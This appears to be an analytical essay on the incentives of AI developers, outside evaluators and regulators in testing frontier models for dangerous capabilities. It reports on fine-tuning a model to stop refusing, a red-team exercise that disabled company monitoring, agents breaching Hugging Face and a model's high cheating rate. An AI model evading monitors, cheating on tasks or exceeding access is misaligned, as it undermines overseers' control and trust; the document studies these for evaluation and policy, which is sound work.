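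Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for new weapons and for the automation of AI research. To meet the new biology threshold, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not meet this threshold.

There is a good case for the change, because a threshold that counts any gain in productivity would include a decent search engine, and a developer that treated every model as over the threshold would learn nothing from testing for it. Anthropic also explained the problem publicly before it changed the text. But the new threshold would miss a model that greatly sped up attackers who already had the expertise without replacing any of them. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had said it was uncertain how far the model might speed up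 such attackers.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution for experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He now expects developers to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if it falls short of a threshold. He would still allow changes, because a company that can never relax a rule will write only weak ones. But he proposes a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, which means developers would sometimes keep a rule they have come to think is mistaken, despite real drawbacks. That seems right, because outsiders can't tell whether a correction is sincere or just convenient if it comes as a model reaches the old threshold.

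Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI's April 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. When a developer removes a risk category, it has no threshold to cross in that area and much less reason to run the test.

The same revision of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's refusal to commit alone to its stricter standard has a similar effect. Such clauses reduce K once a rival has released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, so a developer loses less by admitting that its own model is dangerous. They also increase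 the harm done when one developer misses a danger, since a rival may relax its own safeguards in response.

### The November 2026 judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold. Part of the evidence came from the 16-hour exercise, in which some participants worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others on rare earths. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that matching the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the report rated highest overall came from a team of bacteriophage experts.

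The feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion, because a plan that probably won't work is of limited use to an attacker, even if the model helps to write it quickly. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the threshold, but he asks what higher number would have changed the decision, and the passages he quotes don't include one. He also doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability, since someone may find a way around the weaknesses that limit these models.

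His doubt about the method concerns elicitation. Anthropic's policy is concerned with well-funded teams, which would have months to learn which of the model's suggestions to trust, try other tools and discard bad plans. The exercise shows what people can do with the model in two working days. The exercise would be more informative if Anthropic gave some teams several weeks and published how fast the feasibility scores rose. If the scores stayed near 3, the judgement would be much stronger.

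Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's separate judgement that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, citing an estimate by METR among other things. His agreement with Anthropic on biology is more credible because he doesn't automatically accept the company's conclusions.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic has repeatedly added safeguards before a test obliged it to, so avoiding K is not all that developers want. gentic.news, a news site about AI, notes that the company activated its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 although it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since treated several models as having reached the lower biology threshold, while saying that it is hard to be confident whether they have.

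It has also acted on the higher threshold without declaring it crossed. Mythos 5 and 5.1 had additional biology safeguards of this sort, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the same for that model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities and offered it only to a few partners for defensive work. A footnote in the system card states that Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction.

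These decisions cost the company sales and annoyed its users, so they are evidence against the view that developers care only about getting a model out. They fit the payoff model if Anthropic gives a little weight to the harm to others, or fears that an incident would cost it more than a fine. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the tests, since a developer may add safeguards because its tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic did with the lower threshold.

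gentic.news argues that relying on proof biases results towards "not crossed", because uncertain evidence leaves a model below the line. It suggests intermediate warning levels that would make uncertainty count in favour of caution. This would help with the developer's incentives as well. With one threshold, a developer faces the whole of K at once and gains a lot from a score just below it. If it faced a quarter of K at each of four levels, a slightly lower score would save it far less.

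### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the model further to try to make it as dangerous as a capable attacker could. Testers often leave out this kind of training.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it noticeably less capable. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. In early experiments it was worst at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, so they had another OpenAI model, o3,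 insert errors into real instructions and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The model still fell short of experts at correcting laboratory instructions, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. The hacking training achieved little. No version of the model got through any of the simulated networks without hints, and none of the other techniques the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery if every attempt were on a live system.

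OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold for biology or hacking. OpenAI then released the model.

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six for further tests. One change made high scores less likely. OpenAI corrected the test on laboratory instructions, an earlier version of which had overestimated what models could do, and reran all the models.

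The threshold was the urgent matter that remained partly open. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. This weakens the conclusion considerably. Much of the argument was that gpt-oss was less capable than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. But METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. Someone who doubts the rating of o3 has no published criterion for checking the rating of gpt-oss.

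Wallace and colleagues say they may not have drawn out gpt-oss's full capabilities, because their training data were small and included no examples of unknown flaws in real software, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. They still put in much more effort than most danger tests involve. Their comparison with other open models also went against OpenAI's interest, because they gave those models no malicious training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

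OpenAI's thoroughness fits the payoff model fairly well. After an open release, any university or rival can retrain the model and publish the result, so a developer that missed something would very likely be found out. The developer also can't withdraw the model or add safeguards later, which makes a missed danger more serious. Outsiders have much less chance to check a model that runs only on a company's own servers. The test shows that a developer can do this work when it wants to, but not that developers make the same effort for the closed models that earn most of their money.

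### When it is safer not to look

Legal liability should encourage testing, because it makes a developer pay for more of the harm its model causes, but it can discourage testing if the penalty depends on what the developer knew. Suppose a developer finds that its model can help to make a weapon, adds safeguards and releases the model, and somebody gets past the safeguards. The victims' lawyers can use the test report to show that the company knew of the danger. A competitor that never ran the test can argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

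A duty to disclose dangerous findings has a similar problem. In the illustration, suppose each disclosed finding costs the developer another $100 million in lost customers and lawsuits. K rises to $300 million, and the break-even chance of being caught rises from 20% to 40%. A developer facing a 30% chance would previously have kept testing, but now gains by stopping early.

The law can judge developers by what a competent test would have found, so that they gain nothing from ignorance. A disclosure law can also require developers to report both how hard they tested and what they found. A developer that found nothing after an afternoon of testing would then have to report how brief the test was.

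Direct evidence that a developer has skipped a test for legal reasons is hard to find, because such a decision would leave few public traces. Bad publicity from disclosing a fault is easier to find. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that some of its biology filters had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the document, publicity that a company with the same fault would have avoided by keeping quiet.

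Some readers reward openness. Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic after reading the report, because the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also admitted that late in its testing it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. A purely self-interested developer would probably have left this out. But there are few specialist readers, and their good opinion may not make up for the damage from a lawsuit.

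### The charge that developers exaggerate

Critics also make the opposite accusation, that developers talk up the danger of their models to attract attention or get rules that suit them. A company that withholds a model as too dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. A company that already has expensive safeguards would benefit from a law that forces its competitors to buy them too.

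Anthropic's timing and language give the critics some support. It described Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a "striking leap", and at launch it advertised Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. In September 2026 it published a long report on misuse of its models, including attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that the company was then planning to go public, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days before the report.

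*How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis, suggests that the leap was modest on at least one measure, UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average than the trend would predict, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost exactly tied with it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in the best of its ten attempts. However, there are only a few comparable results, and they depend heavily on the budget. Anthropic's claim also rested on the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, which is a different skill from working through a simulated network.

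The best reply to critics who say that developers want frightening results for publicity is that Anthropic has passed up easy chances to report them. In early 2026 it could have followed the literal wording of its higher biology threshold and announced that Mythos Preview had crossed it. Instead it decided that the wording was wrong, and it has judged later models to be below the threshold as well. OpenAI similarly concluded that gpt-oss was not highly dangerous, even after trying hard to make it so.

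A reputation for building dangerous models can also harm a developer. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch, following a US export-control directive. Whatever the government's exact reasons, a developer that advertises extraordinary hacking abilities can hardly count on regulators to respond only in ways that help it.

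For some kinds of danger, the publicity from a high score can still bring the developer a benefit B, which reduces the cost of crossing the threshold from K to K − B. With B at $120 million, the net cost in the illustration is $80 million. That is less than the developer's own share of the harm, so it gains from testing harder even if nobody would ever catch it testing too weakly. If B exceeds K, the developer also gains from a false alarm.

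B is probably largest for hacking, because people who defend computer systems will pay for a model that can attack such systems. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first to defenders and infrastructure providers. Hardly any legitimate customer will pay for skill at making biological weapons, although many want help with ordinary biology. Readers therefore have more reason to look for over-elicitation in a developer's hacking results and for under-elicitation in its biological weapons results, but motive alone doesn't show that either result is wrong.

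## Work out what the outside evaluator gains from finding something

An outside evaluator doesn't pay for safeguards or lose sales when a model crosses a capability threshold, so it lacks the developer's main reason for stopping a danger test early. It also gains from a striking result, which brings attention and donations and makes its work look necessary. But a mild result keeps it on good terms with the developer, which decides whether it can test the next model and may later become its client or hire its staff. Many evaluators also have too little time or money to push a model hard, whichever result would suit them.

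### What a striking result brings

METR says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about AI's capabilities and risks "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". A warning serves that mission more visibly than an all-clear. METR also relies mainly on donations, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to *Updates*, its running list of posts. It published several worrying findings in those months, but that doesn't show that donors were paying for them, because models were improving quickly, which would have alarmed the same donors anyway. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists media sentiment, past incidents, benchmark scores and market adoption among the things funders respond to, but it treats charities, venture capitalists and governments as one group.

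An evaluator that wants a striking result can get one without falsifying anything, either by improving the scaffold until the model succeeds or by opening its summary with the worst of several findings. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives prominence to a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and who disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the report then adds two points that an organisation seeking only to alarm people would have left out. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

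For some abilities, a high score benefits both the evaluator and the developer. A long time horizon on software tasks, for example, gives the evaluator a striking finding and the developer good publicity. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models. The evaluator's two interests conflict mainly over results that would embarrass the developer or force it to act.

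### What a mild result protects

Evaluators depend on developers most for access. METR lists fifteen reports on particular models since 2023, and it produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator needs an invitation to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The developer also decides what an invitation includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of its four embedded assessors and notes that nobody was forcing the company to embed them. He points out that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

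METR has explained how this dependence affected its own work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents inside those companies could start running without permission. METR says in a footnote that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It let companies withdraw silently at any point until they approved the use of their information, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

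Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary good practice. A developer's ability to withdraw without public notice matters more, because readers of a report on four companies can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew when the findings looked bad. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an exit clause may attract developers that would otherwise refuse, but lets them keep adverse findings from the public.

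Developers have had different amounts of control over what METR publishes. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could redact their own information but had no right to approve the report. A month later, METR (2026) published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post because METR had received sensitive information. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

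OpenAI approved METR's post even though it reports Sol's high rate of cheating. Readers still can't know what an earlier draft contained, or what METR left out because it expected OpenAI to object.

A developer can also redact the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know that they are taking the conclusion partly on trust.

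METR has nevertheless criticised the companies it depends on. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic continued to work with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". METR then reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

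So an evaluator can publish criticism and get more access afterwards. A developer may even want some criticism, since praise means little from an evaluator that never finds fault. But both reviews came out about three months after the reports they examined, so they don't show how a developer would treat an evaluator whose finding delayed a launch.

### Short deadlines and limited access

METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, ran five tasks, and called the evaluation preliminary. A few days of scaffold work had made a large difference to o1-preview, so a ten-day limit can matter a lot.

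Evaluators also often get the wrong version of the model for measuring danger. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that government agencies and other outsiders mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they could not get a version without them. A LessWrong post, *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, quotes the British institute's list of what evaluators need. The list includes a version without refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, and access for fine-tuning. Some developers have since met some of these needs. For the Sol test, OpenAI gave METR what it called a "railfree" version and let it read the model's unedited reasoning.

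A short deadline lowers the score even if the evaluator is eager to find something. This suits a developer that wants a low score, and the developer usually sets the deadline. An outsider who sees only a weak test can't tell whether the developer was in a hurry, was protecting secrets or preferred not to know.

### How the type of evaluator changes its interests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them. Developers ran 68% themselves, and outside organisations ran the other 166 or so. The same outside evaluators repeatedly did evaluations for different developers, and some took money from developers they helped to evaluate. Much of the funding came from a small set of charities, companies and governments.

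| Type of evaluator | Main source of money | What a striking result can bring | What a mild result can protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit that refuses payment from developers | Donations | Attention and further donations | Access to the next model; staff's job prospects |
| Firm paid by the developer | Fees | A name for finding what others miss | The next contract |
| Government institute | Public funds | Proof to ministers that it is needed | Access that developers grant voluntarily |
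| Academics | Salaries and research grants | Publication and citations | Usually little |

A firm paid by the developer has the clearest reason to go easy on the model, because a developer that dislikes the result can hire another firm next time. That incentive is weaker if the firm has many clients and relies on its reputation with all of them. It reverses if the client is a business deciding whether to use the model, which wants to know about faults. Curi reports that Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, is one of many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients.

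An investment can give an evaluator a reason to be lenient or harsh, depending on whose model it tests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of the assessors OpenAI chose in November, in April 2025. An evaluator funded by OpenAI's rival would have a reason to be harsh on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman adds that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

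Taxpayers fund government institutes, so they don't need the developer's money. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. A reassuring result serves that mission as well as an alarming one. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes participation in outside assessments as voluntary and limited to a few developers. An institute that relies on voluntary access has much the same reason as METR to avoid a quarrel with the developer.

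### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR permanent, employee-like access. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Critics replied that METR was too close to the companies to fill that role.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties, Gyges argues, would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

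The argument about money is less direct. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also points to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded a programme at RAND, an American research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

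*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar case about the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that includes METR. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

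Some of the cases involve individual staff. Bak-Coleman reports, citing METR's disclosures, that one evaluator on the October assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR still answered "No" on the forum's checklist, where the relevant question covers only simultaneous employment. He also names a METR researcher who had come from OpenAI and contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.

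Personal ties became an issue after METR helped investigate how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That is a good answer if the talks about the seat also began afterwards, but Curi doesn't say when they began.

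METR's general reply is that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. It acknowledges the free tokens, names many of its donors, and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. The companies and some safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked for a developer are well placed to judge what its models can do. They have a point about elicitation, because someone who has spent years with a company's models probably knows better than a newcomer how to get the most out of them.

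These replies don't fully answer the point about investors. METR's funding statement excludes company employees but doesn't mention people who hold shares in the companies. Still, if a donor's stake in Anthropic influenced METR, it should make METR gentle with Anthropic in particular, but METR has publicly rejected one of that company's main safety arguments. Bak-Coleman says his concern is the structure and how far the public can trust it, rather than anyone's conduct.

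Critics also accuse these evaluators of belonging to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and in which many members fear an AI catastrophe. That tie would tend to make an evaluator too alarmed, whereas friends at Anthropic would tend to make it too lenient. These biases may not cancel out, because an evaluator could overstate the danger of AI in general while being too lenient with a particular company. Readers should therefore look for each bias separately.

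Published evidence suggests, and METR admits, that its dependence has affected what it reveals and how hard it argues over redactions. There is much less evidence that it has changed METR's conclusions, but a finding that METR toned down or never pursued would leave no public trace.

### What happens after an evaluator finds a danger

An evaluator that wants to make AI safer gains most when a developer fixes a problem the evaluator found. Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence of such fixes in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They classed 211 as adverse, meaning that each came from a test, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible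 hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. To count, a response had to be publicly documented by the company and credited to the evaluator's finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, and only one case led to binding action.

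About 19% of the published findings were adverse, a far smaller share than we would expect if evaluators routinely published only alarming results. The true share of worrying results may be higher, because a finding about an unnamed model would not have counted as adverse. Evaluators may also have left dull results unpublished, which the study could not detect.

The figures also suggest that evaluators get little visible credit from developers for finding a danger. Suppose another month of elicitation would raise the chance of finding a significant danger by ten percentage points. If developers publicly fix 14% of such findings, the extra month raises the chance of a public fix by only 1.4 percentage points. News coverage comes sooner and doesn't require the developer to act. An evaluator that has to justify its budget may therefore choose tests that will interest journalists over tests that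 would help engineers.

The study can't show how often developers ignore findings, because it did not count private fixes. A company that repaired a fault quietly, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Developers have reason to do this, since publicly crediting an evaluator amounts to admitting that their own tests missed something. An evaluator working closely with a developer may know about such repairs and find them rewarding, even though it can't show them to its donors. The 86% is best read as the share of findings that led to no public, credited action, and the share that developers ignored could be much smaller.

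### Academics who test old models

Doctors, lawyers and teachers who test a chatbot for a journal article rarely depend on its developer, but many of their tests are still weak. For *Frontier Lag*, first published in May and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large research index for papers dated January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 evaluated a named language model on a practical task. The papers came mainly from medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

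Gringras and Salahshoor measured how outdated the models were using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For 12,668 papers, they could compare the model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

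The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text state when the researchers ran their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for the rest. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure, though researchers who report dates may also choose their models more carefully. Gringras and Salahshoor also used a language model for most of the reading and checked it mainly against other language models. The finding that academics usually test models behind the best available holds despite these problems, but 10 points may be too high.

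Reporting on elicitation was poor too. Some models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Of 524 full-text papers on such models, 111 (21.2%) stated which setting the researchers had used. Gringras and Salahshoor show why several modest shortcuts matter. If a tester makes nine choices and each preserves 95% of what the model can do, the test captures 0.95^9, or 63%, of its ability. At 90% each, it captures 39%. They caution that the choices aren't independent, since a better prompt may make up for a missing tool.

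Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim to know why academics test this way, and they say they aren't accusing anyone of bad faith. They mention slow publication and lack of access as possible causes. Cheaper models and a shortage of engineering skill probably contribute too. Loyalty to a developer is unlikely to explain thousands of papers in fields such as medicine and law.

An outside evaluator may even get more attention for a low score. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with no tools and no extended reasoning. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The imagined researchers get a striking result because they put in so little effort. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts they studied draw conclusions about AI in general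 rather than about the model tested.

These papers mostly measure useful skills, not dangerous ones, so we can't assume the gap is the same size in tests by METR or UK AISI. But officials and journalists cite academic papers as evidence of what AI can't do. Before relying on a reported failure, a reader should find out which model the researchers tested, when, and with what tools and settings. If the paper doesn't include these details, the score is at best a minimum for that model and very weak evidence of what a newer one can do.

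## Work out what the regulator gains from more or less testing

How hard officials want a model tested depends largely on which mistakes they expect to be blamed for. They don't lose sales when a model crosses a threshold, and they don't have to attract donations. Economists and political scientists have studied the effect of blame mostly in drug approval, where a regulator usually suffers more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a good one. An AI regulator may well suffer more for delaying a good model than for allowing a harmful one.

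### The two errors of a drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that harms people, or hold back one that would have helped them. These errors correspond to the missed danger and the false alarm in a capability test. When an approved drug kills people, their families can tell reporters and Congress can ask who approved it. Most people who die because a good drug came too late never learn that it could have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings on its approvals were too frequent to count.

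Frances Kelsey, one of the agency's most famous officials, made her name in the early 1960s by refusing to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and estimated that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the fall had begun before the law and had also happened in other countries. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can count the patients whom an undeveloped drug would have helped.

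Officials pay more attention to delay when the people waiting are organised. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (Carpenter, 2002) found that the agency approved drugs faster for diseases with richer patient groups and more press coverage.

Deadlines also give officials a reason to avoid delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, and the agency agreed to review most drugs within set times. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but stood by their main finding.

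AI policy has a similar problem with deadlines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint under which a federal centre must test each new model but can't block it. If the centre runs late, the developer may go ahead. The institute says such a requirement has force only as far as the centre has the staff and tools to keep up. A developer could therefore benefit from an underfunded tester without arguing for a weak test.

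### How blame changes the decision

A short calculation shows how much blame can matter. Let q be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm if officials release a dangerous model, and D the loss if they block a safe one. Someone who counts both costs in full should block the model when qH is greater than (1 − q)D, which means when

q > D / (D + H).

Now suppose officials feel only a share a of the harm and a share b of the cost of delay. They block when

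q > bD / (bD + aH).

With invented figures of $10 billion for H and $1 billion for D, the results are:

| What officials are blamed for | Share of harm felt, a | Share of delay felt, b | They block if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors, in full | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Mainly harm | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| Mainly delay | 5% | 50% | 50% |

Officials who are honest and agree about how dangerous a model is can still want different amounts of testing, depending on what they are blamed for. Officials blamed mainly for harm will keep asking for tests until the chance of danger falls below 1%, while those blamed mainly for delay will release most models without further testing, since only very strong evidence of danger would change their minds.

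A regulator's legal powers affect a and b. The FDA approves every new drug, so people blame it when one turns out to be bad. An agency with no power to approve or block AI models can say that the developer made the decision to release them. If Congress gave an AI regulator the power to license models, the regulator would probably become more cautious.

### Why an AI regulator may prefer less testing

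Governments want their AI companies to succeed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US federal government, worried about overregulation, has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, and that international meetings have turned from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The department told CAISI to test AI systems for national security risks, but also to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American technology. If CAISI publishes a finding that an American model is dangerous, the finding gives foreign governments an argument for such regulation.

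Rivalry with China makes delay look worse to officials who fear falling behind, because they count a lost month as a loss of national power. But it can also make them want more testing, since a model that can break into computer systems is a weapon they need to understand. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among them after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. This suggests that officials' views of the two errors can change within weeks if an ability bears on something they already care about. It gives less reason to expect such a change over harms with no military use.

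Government testers also need the companies' cooperation. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes CAISI as the government's voluntary testing ground for developers. Companies can therefore stop taking part. In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary transparency extends "only as far as tech companies will allow". The letter, which ARI (2026) published, called for mandatory, independent audits.

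The institutes hire from the companies and lose staff to them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic, and Jade Leung left OpenAI to become chief technology officer of UK AISI. Banning the institutes from hiring company staff would probably deprive them of much of their skill at elicitation. A rule that kept staff from testing the models of a recent or likely future employer would do less damage.

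Regulators also have a reason to avoid testing, because a bad result would put pressure on them to act. An official who learns that a model is dangerous must demand safeguards, try to block the release, or let it go ahead and risk somebody discovering later that the government knew. If the official never ordered the test, they can say that nobody knew. Developers have the same reason to avoid testing when their liability depends on what they knew, but a regulator with few lawyers and no clear powers may feel it more strongly.

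### Who has to prove what

What happens after an inconclusive test depends on who has the burden of proof. The release should stop if the developer must show that its model is safe, but it goes ahead if the government must show that the model is dangerous.

A developer gains from a test that finds nothing in either case. When it carries the burden, though, how much it gains should depend on how likely the test was to find something. Suppose officials start with a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test detects the ability, if it is there, with probability p and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the remaining chance is

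0.2(1 − p) / [0.2(1 − p) + 0.8].

| Chance that the test detects the ability, p | Remaining chance of danger if it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1% |

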